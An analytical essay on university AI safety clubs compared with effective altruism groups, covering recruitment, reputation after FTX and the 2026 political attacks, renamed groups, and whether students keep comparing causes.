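An AI safety club probably has a lower c because its advertisements appeal to students who are already interested in AI, some of whom would have found the field without help. A commenter on *AI safety field building vs EA CB* wrote that university AI safety groups generally don't create an interest in AI, and that EA groups may do so more often. Khire and colleagues report that at Georgia Tech, almost every member who completed a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in the field had shown an early interest in AI safety.

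But students who are interested in AI do not necessarily plan to work on its safety. A strong programmer who never hears of the club may take an ordinary software job, in which case the club's influence could be large. A larger share of applicants to an AI safety club than to an EA group could also enter the field, because they are closer to having the skills employers want. Some EA applicants will choose global health or animal welfare instead. They count as zero in this calculation, although an EA group would rightly consider them successes.

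The formula also leaves out speed, since a person who would have entered the field eventually adds nothing to the yield, even if the group got them there a year sooner. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that friends in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety had perhaps led her to take it seriously six months earlier. An organiser at the University of Chicago estimated that a first research project could save a beginner about a year.

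A club benefits from applicants only if it has room for them. Georgia Tech's technical fellowship received 150 applications in autumn 2025 and accepted about 58. Khire and colleagues say that they missed several great applicants for lack of capacity, and that selection is noisy. When the number of places is fixed, extra applications help only by giving organisers more people to choose from, so five times the applications will usually bring less than five times the benefit.

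### Track records

McCurdy thought EA groups had a pretty good record. Nearly everyone at a 2023 summit of group organisers had been influenced by an EA group, though that is to be expected at a meeting of organisers. Her reasons for doubting the AI safety success stories were more convincing. The clubs were only about a year old and at top universities, with exceptional organisers and a lot of money. She also argued that an excellent EA group might produce more AI safety workers than a mediocre AI safety group.

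HAIST, under its new name, and MAIA were still active in July 2026, when Chin and Rodskog called them some of the field's strongest sources of talent. It is still uncertain whether an ordinary club with an ordinary budget can do as well.

Chin and Rodskog also support their case for more AI safety groups with a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers without prompting. Bergal reports that university groups were the most common answer, named by 82 of 329 people (25 per cent), followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours with 20 per cent.

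The published category combines EA groups and AI safety groups. Bergal says the answers mainly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, when very few AI safety groups existed, so most of the 82 people probably had EA groups in mind. The survey is therefore better evidence for EA groups than for the kind Chin and Rodskog want to start. It has other weaknesses too. Some respondents came through organisations that do this sort of recruiting, and the funder of many of the groups ran the survey. It also covered only people who had entered the field or were close to it, so it cannot show what share of a group's members get that far.

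Individual stories show that EA groups did reach technically able students. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that he had expected to go into finance and had thought AI safety rather weird. He made friends through Cambridge's EA group and began to think he should act on these ideas in his career. Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, put his university EA group first among his influences and said it had introduced him to AI safety.

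HAIST has similar stories. Adam Kaufman had long thought superintelligent AI would be frightening, but assumed it would not arrive in his lifetime. He joined HAIST's reading group, made most of his close friends there and now works at Redwood Research. He thought the club had probably made a real difference to his path. Bergal chose all these examples and says they are somewhat cherry-picked. They show that some technical students do join EA groups, but not which kind of group reaches more of them.

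Georgia Tech has the longest record of a move from an AI safety programme within an EA group to a separate AI safety group. The EA group's AI safety course was popular in 2022, so the EA name did not prevent a young group from filling a technical programme. Gaurav Sett founded the separate AI Safety Initiative that year, according to Georgia Tech's news office. By April 2026 more than 70 students were taking its fellowship each semester, and members had published 13 papers at leading conferences in two years.

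The club kept growing long after it had its own name. Yixiong and Parv reported in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that the technical fellowship received over 160 applications in 2024–25. The next year's figures add up to 238, and a policy fellowship drew another 121. The organisers found that mailing lists for particular degrees and subjects were the most effective outreach for the effort involved, a method any student group can use. Over 90 per cent of organisers and engaged members had taken the fellowship, but fewer than 20 per cent of those who took it became engaged members.

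The 15 or more placements of 2025–26 are harder to interpret. Fifteen is 9 per cent of the roughly 169 people the club accepted into its fellowships that year, but this is not a success rate for that intake, because some of those placed had joined earlier. The placements also include policy jobs, for which machine-learning skills may matter little. Khire and colleagues give much of the credit to one-to-one conversations. Parv, for example, became an organiser soon after a dinner with Yixiong and is now chief of staff at METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems.

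Other clubs report less success. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, Josh says he knew of about seven former participants in the University of British Columbia club who now work in AI safety. He guessed that the club had contributed to some of their decisions to enter the field, but he had expected more from its members given the strong interest on campus.

Georgia Tech's organisers are well placed to measure their fellowship's effect, because they turned away about 90 technical applicants in autumn 2025. Two or three years later, they could compare the applicants they nearly accepted with those who barely got in. If similar numbers of both had entered AI safety, the fellowship would have changed few careers, however many people had applied.

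## Whether distance from effective altruism protects a group's reputation

Giving an AI safety club its own name can help it reach more students, and can also stop people from judging it by what they think of effective altruism. Organisers with the second aim are worried about reputational spillover, in which learning about one group changes someone's opinion of another group they connect with it.

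Much of the worry dates from the collapse of FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had said he went into finance to make a fortune to give away, and in 2024 a court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. A club that read papers about neural networks had no part in the fraud, but it could still lose members or allies if people linked it to effective altruism, which he had promoted.

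Reputational harm can also spread from AI safety to EA. In *AI safety field building vs EA CB*, Jeyapragasan favoured some unusual spending and expected it to harm EA's reputation less if it were done under a name other than EA. Poor technical work could do similar damage, since a professor who reads a careless paper from an AI safety club may think less of an EA group with the same organisers.

In autumn 2026, a series of warnings about AI brought hostile attention to all of EA. According to Khaleej Times, the New York Post called the movement a "wacky cult", and a White House memo accused it of preferring to save "shrimp over families". An EA group that mostly raises money for malaria nets may now have its own reasons to want distance from AI safety.

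EA's reputation harms an AI safety club only if someone has heard of EA, thinks badly of it, connects the club with it and acts differently as a result. How often this happens probably differs among students, professors and employers.

### What students think of effective altruism

Jeyapragasan wrote in June 2023 that the scandals had affected top students' opinion of EA much less than he had expected, and that most of them saw the FTX crash as an example of cryptocurrency being crazy or fake. He also cited a survey by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to EA, in which only 20 per cent of people who had heard of EA had heard of FTX.

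*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, published the same month, gives results from campuses. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked students what EA meant and where they had first heard of it. Of the 233 who had come across EA, 13 (5.6 per cent) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. In May 2023 CEA asked organisers of university groups how worried they were about their group's image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two organisers mentioned FTX. Both said they had seen no effect, though one thought this might change in the autumn.

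These results support Jeyapragasan's impression, but the interview questions were not ideal for measuring damage. A student who thought less of EA because of FTX could still define effective altruism without mentioning FTX. One reader suggested asking people directly what negative opinions of EA they had, if any. The researchers guessed that EA's association with the technology industry, or with taking a highly paid job to donate, put off more people than FTX did.

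The number of people completing EA introductory fellowships in the Netherlands fell from 291 in 2022 to 212 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2024 forum discussion. This is the one hint of a larger effect, but the figures are second-hand, and the fall could have other causes, such as organisers graduating or students choosing AI safety courses instead.

Rethink Priorities has since asked American adults about EA in a repeated national survey called Pulse. In the first wave, which ran from July to September 2024, 12 per cent said they had heard of effective altruism. But 8 per cent also said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers made up, so the researchers asked people to explain EA in their own words. *Pulse 2024* puts genuine awareness at about 2 per cent on a generous reading of the explanations and below 1 per cent on a strict one. Among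 people who counted as aware on the generous reading, 70 per cent felt positive about EA and 22 per cent negative. Among those who counted on the strict reading, the figures were 51 and 38 per cent.

The second wave surveyed about 5,600 adults between February and April 2025. In Jamie Elsey's report for Rethink Priorities, 65 to 70 per cent of those aware of EA felt positive about it and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. Elsey found no reliable difference between the two waves, although opinion may appear to have improved among people who knew EA well. One per cent of the sample is only about 56 people, so these percentages can vary a lot by chance.

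People who had heard of FTX gave EA lower ratings, averaging 4.4 against 5.6 among the strictly counted group. Some of them may have heard of EA only because of the scandal and never had a good opinion of it to lose, so learning about FTX would not necessarily lower everyone else's opinion by the same amount.

Students at selective universities are more likely than other people to know about EA, and one estimate puts average awareness at elite American universities above 10 per cent. If 10 per cent of students know of EA and between 20 and 38 per cent of those dislike it, then 2 to 4 per cent of all students dislike it, or four to eight people in a lecture course of 200. This is a rough calculation because it assumes that students have the same opinions of EA as adults in general. The share could be higher among computer science students, whom AI safety clubs most want, because more of them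 are men than in most subjects, and men were two to three times as likely as women to know about EA.

EA's name therefore probably deters few students directly. A student with nothing against EA may still prefer "AI safety" to "effective altruism". In tests of public responses to different terms, people generally liked specific causes such as AI safety better than effective altruism or longtermism.

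### Professors and policy employers

There is much less evidence about professors. Jeyapragasan reported that graduate students and professors had engaged much more with AI safety groups than with groups focused on EA or existential risk. He thought this was because people with expertise prefer a club that discusses their subject. His observation is a reason to run serious technical events, but it does not show that professors avoid the EA name.

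A reader of the 2023 survey summary asked whether anyone had studied opinions of EA among machine-learning researchers and academics at leading universities. The reader guessed that these groups would be more negative than the public because they know about EA without belonging to it. A co-author replied that they knew of no plans for such a study but would find it useful, since people had various theories about how AI safety projects should present themselves to AI researchers.

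Professors also have more at stake than students. When students started an AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires, a faculty member sent emails on its behalf, vouched for it and attended most of its sessions. A professor who risks their credibility for a club has good reason to find out who runs and funds it. But the more immediate problem for many clubs may be that they know few professors. In 2024, organisers of AI safety groups were very confident that most large groups did too little to reach faculty.

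Ties to effective altruism could hurt a group's reputation most among policy employers. The 2023 summary reports secondhand that FTX had "unusually spooked" people who work in policy, and calls this plausible. But one author suspected that effective altruists in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles.

That suspicion is reasonable, because FTX upset people inside the movement far more than most people outside it. Of 951 effective altruists who rated their satisfaction with the movement before and after the collapse, 43 per cent gave a lower rating for the period after it and only 4 per cent gave a higher one. However, one person in the movement has reported that friendly organisations said outright that they did not want to be publicly associated with EA. A national survey would not detect a loss like this, since it may involve only a dozen influential people.

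Association with EA has since become more damaging in Washington. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, describes a memo circulating in the White House in September 2026 that attacked EA as catastrophist, globalist and sectarian. Axios first reported the memo. Official Defense Department accounts posted slogans such as "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has argued that organisations tied to EA belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for stricter regulation of AI.

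A student who wants to work for the Trump administration has a reason to avoid being associated with EA. However, having an AI safety club on their CV would not be much safer, even if the club had no connection with EA, because Trump and his allies also object to warnings about AI. Trump has called the risk from AI a hoax.

Other policy employers may view EA differently. Elsey's respondents who had not heard of EA read a short description mentioning global poverty, factory farming and AI. Among Democrats, 67 per cent responded positively and 4 per cent negatively, compared with 50 and 10 per cent of Republicans. The respondents were members of the public who answered more than a year before the attacks of autumn 2026. The attacks also targeted organisations and well-known people, so it is hard to say how any employer would treat a 21-year-old who once ran a reading group.

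### How easily people find the connection

A different name protects a club's reputation only if people do not connect the club with EA anyway. In 2026, critics of EA often made such connections, and on slight evidence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he is not part of effective altruism. The Standard reported this but also noted that he was once roommates with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who is now married to Amodei's sister. His case shows that a person can deny belonging to EA and still appear in articles about it, though reporters have more reason to look into the friendships of someone who runs a leading AI company than those of a club president.

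Organisations have had the same experience. The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation of an open letter that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 and of two nonprofits that supported it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Neither nonprofit has effective altruism in its name. The paper connected one of Guidelight's leaders to EA through a 2015 account on an EA forum, a 2016 conference talk and a former job. It connected Encode to EA through its donors.

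Some of the links to EA that the Stanford Review cites are weak. It counts another Guidelight leader's past job at an institute because, it says, the institute's founder is an effective altruist. Such evidence does not show coordination, but a critic can collect it in an afternoon. The paper also treats majority funding from Coefficient Giving as a tie to EA. By that standard, nearly every club that gets its budget from Kairos is tied to EA.

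Campaigns aimed at students have also been linked to effective altruism. Irreplaceable, a protest campaign that started in August 2026, was recruiting student leaders for walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* linked it to the movement, largely because one of the campaign's strategists also worked for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Protos said had EA funding.

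Finding a group's links to effective altruism is also getting easier. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* announced a map of the whole EA network. DataRepublican openly opposes the movement, and such a map can make a brief acquaintance look like an alliance. Still, people may soon be able to check whether a club's adviser or funder appears in such a network just by typing in a name.

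At Harvard, an EA group has faced the criticism directly. The Harvard Salient's *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard* accuses national EA organisations of paying recent graduates to pose as students and win converts, and of steering them into jobs at AI safety bodies. The Salient is another conservative student paper, and the article is an attack rather than a balanced report. CEA closed a programme of paid campus organisers in 2022, so the job advertisement the article quotes may be old.

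These two articles show that students have taken up the political attacks, but not how many other students agree. Publicity may even help recruitment. Zachary Robinson, who runs CEA, told AFP that people were now curious about the movement, and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October.

The name therefore matters most to people who do not look any further, such as a first-year who picks up a leaflet at the activities fair, and matters little to a reporter or government official who checks backgrounds. To reduce its exposure to them, a club would have to change the ties themselves, for example by finding organisers from outside EA and money from the university, which is a much larger sacrifice than changing its name.

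### Effective altruism groups with other names

Some groups that teach effective altruism have left it out of their names. The best documented is Positive Impact Society Erasmus (PISE), which students founded at Erasmus University Rotterdam in 2020. In *Why EA groups should not use Effective Altruism*, the founders wrote that choosing a different name was one of the most cost-effective things a group could do to grow.

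A year later, in *Should you use EA in your group name*, they had changed their minds. Of the 82 long-term student participants they surveyed, 41 replied. Eight preferred the name PISE, 14 preferred EA Erasmus, and 19 had no preference. About half of the eight had already dropped out because they disliked EA's ideas or its academic approach to doing good.

The survey covered only people who had joined under the name PISE, so it missed students whom that name had put off. This makes the result more striking. But one commenter pointed out that people who have spent months in an EA group are likely to warm to the term "effective altruism", so their preferences are a poor guide to what a newcomer would choose.

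The founders also interviewed students who were not members. Some had scrolled through PISE's social media for an hour without noticing the connection to EA, although the group had tried to put EA's name and logo on everything it posted. If students can miss a connection that organisers advertise, many will also miss one that an AI safety club leaves off its posters. Because of the same inattention, people who liked PISE did not think any better of effective altruism, so a separate name can stop good impressions as well as bad ones from spreading between a group and EA.

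Some of PISE's problems came from its particular name, which several students found vague. "AI safety" describes a club's work much more clearly than "positive impact" does. The founders also concluded that people had credited the name with growth that came more from other changes, such as a warmer atmosphere. But they kept the name, and in 2026 Positive Impact Society Erasmus still described itself as "Inspired by effective altruism". As a compromise, a group at the French university ENSAE uses the nickname "Altef" in conversation and in its logo, with its full name as a subtitle.

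Reputation is not always the reason for a new name. Brandeis Effective Altruism became Brandeis Impact in November 2024, according to The Justice's *Senate Log 11/3/24* (2024). Its members told the student union that they wanted more action and community engagement, were not an official chapter and felt increasingly disconnected from the national movement. They may have had other, unstated reasons, but the ones they gave concern what the club does.

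MIT may be another case. The MIT Impact Club draws on "ideas in effective altruism and beyond", and its organisers' profiles mention AI safety, world poverty, biosecurity and animal welfare. It closely resembles an EA group, but it is unclear whether it replaced EA MIT, which still had a page on the EA Forum in 2026.

Outside universities, a network for consultants was more explicit about wanting distance from EA. The reasons it gave for its new name in *Why not consultants for shrimpact?* included "greater brand independence and control", a more professional image, and room for philosophies other than EA.

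If more EA groups rename themselves "Impact" clubs, an AI safety club will gain less from having a different name, because fewer students will see the words "effective altruism" on campus.

### Joint events

In August 2024, about 15 organisers of AI safety groups voted on a list of claims at a workshop. The claims came from documents that groups at seven universities had written separately to avoid copying one another's opinions. The organisers then discussed eight of the claims, mainly the more controversial ones.

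Organisers voted 9 to 3.5 against the claim that an AI safety club could co-host its socials or coworking sessions with the EA club at the same university, and seven wanted to discuss it. But everyone agreed that AI safety groups should collaborate with a general AI club if there was one, and organisers voted 8 to 0.5 for trying to collaborate with an AI ethics club.

The claims were not quite equivalent, so the vote does not establish that the organisers objected to EA in particular. The claim about EA concerned social events, where members make friends and newcomers decide whether they fit in, while the suggested collaboration with an AI club was to bring a safety paper to its reading group. An organiser could vote against weekly dinners with the EA club and still welcome a joint lecture. The voters were also a small group of people who had already chosen to run AI safety clubs, and none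 of them had measured what happened to a club's reputation after a shared dinner.

The organisers were "Uncertain" whether AI safety groups should actively distance themselves from EA groups. Their published summary is easy to misread because its arguments "against" and "in favor" seem to be about integrating the two clubs rather than distancing them. The arguments "against" include worries that EA will put off students who are curious about AI safety, that AI safety will put off students who are curious about EA, and that EA's reputation will affect AI safety groups. The arguments "in favor" are that contact between the clubs can motivate members and that the clubs can help each other, especially if they share organisers.

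Some organisers suggested, as a compromise, that the clubs hold occasional joint events but no regular ones, so that each can develop its own community. This would help students, who could attend the AI safety club regularly without having to join the EA group's social life, and could still go to a joint debate if the subject interested them. It would do less to reassure a wary professor or employer, who may associate the two groups after seeing one joint poster.

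## Whether students lose the habit of comparing causes

A student who goes to an AI safety club every week, and to an EA group only for an occasional joint debate, will hear a lot about AI safety and little about other problems. Critics of separate clubs worry that such a student will never seriously ask whether AI safety is the right problem to work on.

The two kinds of group differ in whether they begin by comparing causes. Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism presents EA as an attempt to answer "one simple question: how can we best improve the world?" MAIA introduces itself as a group of students working to reduce risks from advanced AI, so its members have already settled on one possible answer to the Harvard group's question.

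What students might lose is cause prioritisation as a regular habit, one they return to when the facts change.

### Why the habit might matter

The argument for keeping the habit of comparing causes is that people who have practised it are more likely to notice if the best problem to work on changes, or if the case for AI safety turns out weaker than it looks now, and to switch. On this argument, a club devoted to AI safety has little reason to give its members the practice, since the members who benefit most from it are the ones who leave to work on something else.

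McCurdy made a version of this argument in 2023. She thought a new cause might emerge, and that EA's principles would be useful under many views about what matters most. She also thought good reasoning habits, which organisers usually call "good epistemics", were less naturally built into AI safety groups than into EA groups. She considered EA groups much better at this than most people, but not superb. That made her more worried about AI safety groups, because if students reason poorly even after a course that covers careful reasoning, they may reason worse after one that doesn't. She offered no data for the comparison. She proposed contact between sister clubs as a remedy.

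A commenter on *AI safety field building vs EA CB* asked whether EA would be over if it committed itself to AI safety and the danger proved overblown ten years later. Another reader replied that Jeyapragasan was only proposing to shift some resources. That answers the worry about the movement, but it helps an individual student less, because most people have one career at a time and can't divide it among several causes the way a funder can divide its money.

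On the other hand, plenty of people do valuable work without comparing causes. Cancer researchers rarely ask whether malaria would be a better use of their time, and McCurdy herself noted that many successful movements had focused on a specific problem.

The value of the habit depends on how many students would eventually do more good in another field. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose for illustration that one in ten members of an AI safety club would, and that practice in comparing causes would lead half of them to move. The practice would then help one member in twenty, which seems worth one session of an eight-week course. If only one member in a hundred would do more good elsewhere, it would help one in two hundred, and an organiser could reasonably use the session for something else.

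### Comparing, deferring and choosing within a cause

Three students might all say that they had thought carefully and decided to work on AI safety, and mean different things by it.

One student has compared AI with pandemics, factory farming and global poverty, and can say why she thinks an extra person achieves more in AI. Another has deferred to somebody else's comparison, such as 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems. A third took AI safety for granted and compared options within it, such as a research project on interpretability and an internship in AI policy.

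Deferring is often sensible because nobody has time to check everything. But a student who defers has to wait for the people they trust to notice that a ranking of causes is out of date. The student may also forget that they deferred, and count their own opinion as independent support for the ranking they copied.

In reply to the grounding worry, Jeyapragasan argued that choosing well among the ways to work on AI safety requires many of the principles EA groups teach. People can contribute through theoretical or applied research, governance inside AI companies, government policy, strategy research or advocacy. To choose among these, students have to focus on what produces results and be willing to change course. If they discuss why extinction would be worse than a lesser disaster, they will also run into questions about what we owe future generations.

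Much of the habit carries over to choosing among AI projects. A student choosing between interpretability and policy has to ask which is more neglected and where they would make more difference, and they would ask the same about malaria. However, they can judge both AI projects by how much each reduces the same risk. To compare AI safety with animal welfare, they have to decide how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a small reduction in the chance of human extinction. Choosing among AI projects gives them no practice at that, and leaving AI safety is never one of the options.

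Jeyapragasan also admitted that, in his experience, AI safety groups had put less emphasis on truth-seeking, and that emphasising it there felt "slightly unnatural". He thought the emphasis was easy to justify, because AI safety is confusing and people get little feedback on whether their work helps. His admission deserves some weight because he was arguing for these groups.

### What happened at Columbia

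The grounding argument assumes that EA groups teach students to compare causes. Dave Banerjee (2023) gave reasons to doubt this in *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, written just after he resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group and left the movement. He knew Columbia best but had also talked to organisers at other selective American universities. He acknowledged that his tone was more aggressive than he had intended.

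Banerjee took the introductory fellowship in his first year and quickly fell in love with effective altruism. Three months later he attended an EA conference in San Francisco, followed by a retreat for people building longtermist groups, where he heard many unfamiliar ideas and mostly nodded along. Almost everyone he spoke to told him that AI safety was the most important cause. He knew he should not change his mind too much after each conversation, but he still went home prioritising AI safety. Several months later, after reading some of EA's critics, he decided that he had been duped.

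Banerjee thought retreats had this effect because they make disagreement difficult. Newcomers are in an unfamiliar place and want to fit in. They hear confident claims about subjects they know little about, and the schedule leaves no time to read the counterarguments. Afterwards, people in EA approved when he told them he cared about AI safety, and asked for his reasons only when he began to express doubts. He wished experienced members would ask newcomers why they took AI safety seriously, instead of rushing to help them find internships.

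He also criticised the order of topics in the fellowship, in a week-by-week summary that he called exaggerated but close to the truth:

| Week | Topic |
|---|---|
| 1 | The opportunity to do good with money and time |
| 2 | Differences between charities |
| 3 | Concern for animals |
| 4 | Existential risk |
| 5 | Longtermism |
| 6 | AI |
| 7 | Participants' own views, with the facilitator defending EA against criticism |
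| 8 | Conferences, retreats and other next steps |

Students persuaded by weeks four to six tended to stay. Those who preferred global health or animal welfare might wrongly conclude that EA had no place for them. A group could therefore fill up with people who prioritised AI safety even if it changed few people's minds.

In the last week of a fellowship he led, Banerjee asked the five participants which problem they thought most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI, and he later took this as a sign that something had probably gone wrong. At the time, though, he encouraged those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, and did not follow up with the other three.

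That last detail is more worrying than the vote. Three of the five finished the course without choosing AI safety, so its appeal clearly had limits. But if only the two he encouraged had stayed, everyone left would have supported AI safety, up from 40 per cent of the class, and the next year's newcomers would have met a group that seemed to agree.

### How readers and CEA replied

One reader of Banerjee's post said that two out of five was not very strong evidence of groupthink, and that a better test was whether the students could explain their reasons in their own words or only repeated phrases they had heard. This seems right. Banerjee does not report the two students' reasons or what they had believed before the course.

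Other readers objected to his remark about technical background. One asked whether people need to study climate science before deciding that climate change is the most important problem, or development economics before choosing global poverty. Banerjee had already set a lower bar for mainstream causes, but the reader thought that meant deferring to wider society, which has no reliable method for choosing its causes either. Another reader pointed out that introductory AI safety courses require little technical knowledge.

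These objections succeed against a rule that only people with a background in AI may prioritise AI safety. But part of the case for AI safety depends on technical forecasts, such as how soon AI systems might become dangerous, and beginners have to take most of these on trust. The same is true of beginners who prioritise climate change. In both cases, it helps students to know which parts of the argument they have judged for themselves and which they have accepted from others.

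Several readers thought Banerjee expected too much of undergraduates. One wrote that students new to cause prioritisation should review other people's arguments, and that it is unsurprising if most of them end up with the most popular view. Another agreed that few students should start from scratch, but said they should still judge the existing arguments as well as they can. The first reader had seen what looked like fairly sophisticated evaluation in fellowship sessions at Ivy League universities, but admitted that evaluating and deferring can look quite similar.

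Another reply was that AI safety ought to dominate EA if it is where people can do the most good. Students who compared causes well could all reach the same answer, so their agreement alone proves little about whether they have stopped comparing. But Banerjee was complaining about how students reached that answer, and he allowed that AI safety might be the most important problem.

Readers' own experiences varied. One had helped restart an EA club but left because the other members would not engage with criticism of AI safety. That reader also felt sure they could get funding by pretending to prioritise it. Another remembered a group member who said they "should" believe AI safety was the top cause but turned out to prioritise mental health. An organiser at the University of Waterloo, in Canada, had seen none of the problems Banerjee described. The Waterloo group mostly supported students'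 projects and ran no introductory fellowship, the setting in which most of the problems arose. People who had met senior effective altruists in the San Francisco area said they had been pressed for reasons there, so the easy approval may have come mostly from other students.

McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team, replied that the team was also quite worried about how students reasoned. It had published advice on the subject, and she had given a talk on it. The team interviewed organisers before supporting their groups and raised several counterarguments to see whether they understood the ideas they agreed with. Failing this test was roughly the most common reason for turning a group down. The team told such organisers to study the main arguments before running a group, and encouraged them to reapply. McCurdy said that the team sometimes accepted people it should have turned down,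 and that it knowingly accepted some who did not yet understand important arguments, because students are there to learn.

She had often felt out of place at her first few retreats, but she defended them as a rare chance to think about big ideas and meet people who have acted on them. She encouraged people to keep other communities they could return to, which would challenge what they had heard.

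CEA's screening deals with one cause of the problem, organisers who repeat arguments they do not understand. It would not have stopped a well-read organiser from following up with only the students who chose AI safety. The organiser would have an incentive to do this because, as William MacAskill pointed out in his reply, a group can count new AI safety researchers more easily than people who have reached well-considered conclusions. Pay may have added to this incentive. One reader suggested that organisers who expect more money for promoting AI safety might gradually come to believe in it more. Pay should matter less now that Open Philanthropy no longer pays undergraduates.

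A member of CEA's online courses team said the curriculum already included material on overlooked causes, and guessed that much of the trouble came from how people treated each other. A facilitator of the online course supported this, saying that his participants had no local community to impress and went on to work on AI safety, climate change, biological risks and new charities.

If these two are right, a separate AI safety club could have a worse version of the same problem. It may also have retreats, dinners and close friendships, and everyone there is expected to think AI safety is important. The main difference is that a newcomer knows about that expectation from the start.

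### What the groups teach now

The courses that the two kinds of group offered in 2025 and 2026 differ much as McCurdy expected. The summer 2026 curriculum in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has a self-paced introduction to machine learning and eight weekly topics:

1. trends and forecasts
2. setting the right objectives for AI systems
3. deceptive systems and unintended goals
4. threats
5. controlling and overseeing AI systems
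6. interpretability and testing
7. governance and liability
8. research and careers

None of the eight compares AI with other problems. According to *Week 4*, the session on threats covers AI-enabled bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, people gradually losing control of society, and concentration of power. Students can compare these dangers with each other, which is the kind of comparison Jeyapragasan had in mind, but all four are dangers from AI.

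The Harvard group's courses are similar. AISST's *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* offered an eight-week technical course and a seven-week policy course in 2025. The policy syllabus (AISST, 2025) opens with how neural networks work and why AI progress is unlikely to slow down, rather than with how to choose a problem. Choices like this spread because new groups borrow from established ones. For example, BASIS, another student group, adapted its autumn 2025 policy syllabus from Harvard's.

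Organisers do not seem to have debated the omission much. *AI Safety University Organizing*, the 2024 guide based on 13 groups, summarises organisers' opinions on 27 topics, from free food to succession planning, but comparing AI safety with other causes is not among them. Most of the organisers thought existing AI safety curricula were a strong base for their own courses.

EA courses spend much more time comparing causes. In *Intro to effective altruism*, an eight-week online course whose next round starts on 2 November, participants begin with how to look for the best opportunities to help. In the second week they learn a way to estimate impact and look at global poverty, and in the third they consider whether animals matter. Later, they consider how climate change compares with other risks. NYU EA offers a six-week fellowship that covers global health, animal welfare, AI safety and climate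 change, along with ways to set priorities among them. The Centre for Effective Altruism's follow-up course, the *In-Depth EA Program* (2025), begins with how to compare global problems. The Centre was still running it in July and August 2026, according to its *Courses on effective altruism* (2026).

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also invites disagreement in the handbook behind its introductory course. *About this handbook* says that people in EA disagree about how to divide resources among causes, and it urges readers to ask what evidence would show that an idea was wrong. But the order that bothered Banerjee partly remains. *Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* is still the sixth part of the handbook, although CEA has added at least one reading that appeared after his post.

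EA groups also run courses that assume a cause from the start. EA Warwick's *Reading Groups* lists a fellowship on plant-based and cultivated meat, as well as a course that helps students choose a thesis topic by mapping important global problems. A student who took only the meat fellowship would get no more practice in comparing causes than one who took MAIA's course.

Course outlines are weak evidence of what students learn. Banerjee's group also taught from a broad syllabus, and he still thought that very few members compared causes. The outlines do show that an EA group sets aside time for the comparison, though how well that time is used depends on the facilitator. An AI safety club would first have to add the comparison to its course.

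Columbia now also has a separate AI safety club. In spring 2026 the club offered the course described in *Policy Fellowship* (2026) and recommended a technical course to students who preferred that. A Columbia student who already wants to study AI risk can therefore skip the weeks on charities and animals. Whether that student loses anything depends on how good those weeks would have been.

### One student in three clubs

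Suppose Ruth arrives at university worried about AI and studies computer science and biology. Two years later, AI safety jobs have far more applicants than openings, while teams working on early pandemic detection cannot find enough programmers who understand biology. Ruth would now do more good working on pandemics. Whether she notices this depends partly on which student group she joined.

An EA group that runs an AI track also invites the students who take it to its dinners and other courses. A student on the track may well meet somebody who works on pandemics, and she will probably hear people argue about which problem matters most. But she only has to attend the AI course, and if the group is like the one Banerjee describes at Columbia, most of the people at dinner prioritise AI safety and are delighted that she does too.

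With a sister club, Ruth learns about AI from people who know the subject well, and can hear about other causes from the EA group. McCurdy's plan depends on her going to the EA group. By her third year she has a research project and most of her friends in the AI safety club, so a talk on pandemics competes with both for her time. An organiser who belongs to both groups could help by telling her about the job openings. There is little evidence on how often this happens. University groups staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism have a list of posts they would like somebody to write, which includes an account of how an EA group and an AI safety group coexist at one university.

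In an independent club, Ruth probably learned that AI could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. That might lead her to work on pandemics after all, although she would have learned about them as a branch of AI safety. She could also take CEA's online course, which is free but takes about 28 hours over eight weeks. A student who is happy in AI safety has little reason to spend that long questioning it.

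Ruth's club could do something that takes less work. Banerjee suggested that EA groups run writing fellowships in which students work through their own priorities, and an AI safety club could fit a small version into its session on careers. Ruth would write a page on what would persuade her to leave AI safety, and another member would argue for a different cause. If she wrote that she would reconsider once the field had more good applicants than jobs, she would know to check for that two years later.

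## Whether it matters why a student works on AI safety

Ruth's page about what would persuade her to leave AI safety is useful only if she would act on it, and that depends on why she chose the field. A shortage of programmers in pandemic detection is a good reason to move if she wants to help as many people as possible, but a weaker one if she is in AI safety because she enjoys working out how neural networks function.

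EA groups look for students who want to help others. An AI safety club can also recruit students who are frightened of AI or find the technical problems interesting. This is a large advantage if those students eventually do the same work as the altruistic ones, but the club's organisers should worry about whom they attract if those students are more likely to end up in the wrong jobs.

### Three motives

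A student may work on AI safety out of impartial concern, which means caring about strangers, including people in distant countries and future generations, roughly as much as about anyone else. EA groups appeal mainly to this motive. A second motive is fear for oneself and one's family, which depends on believing that AI could kill people who are alive today but not on any moral philosophy. A third is technical curiosity, and even a student who thinks AI is harmless may want to know what happens inside a neural network. The Harvard and MIT clubs aimed much of their early publicity at technical interest.

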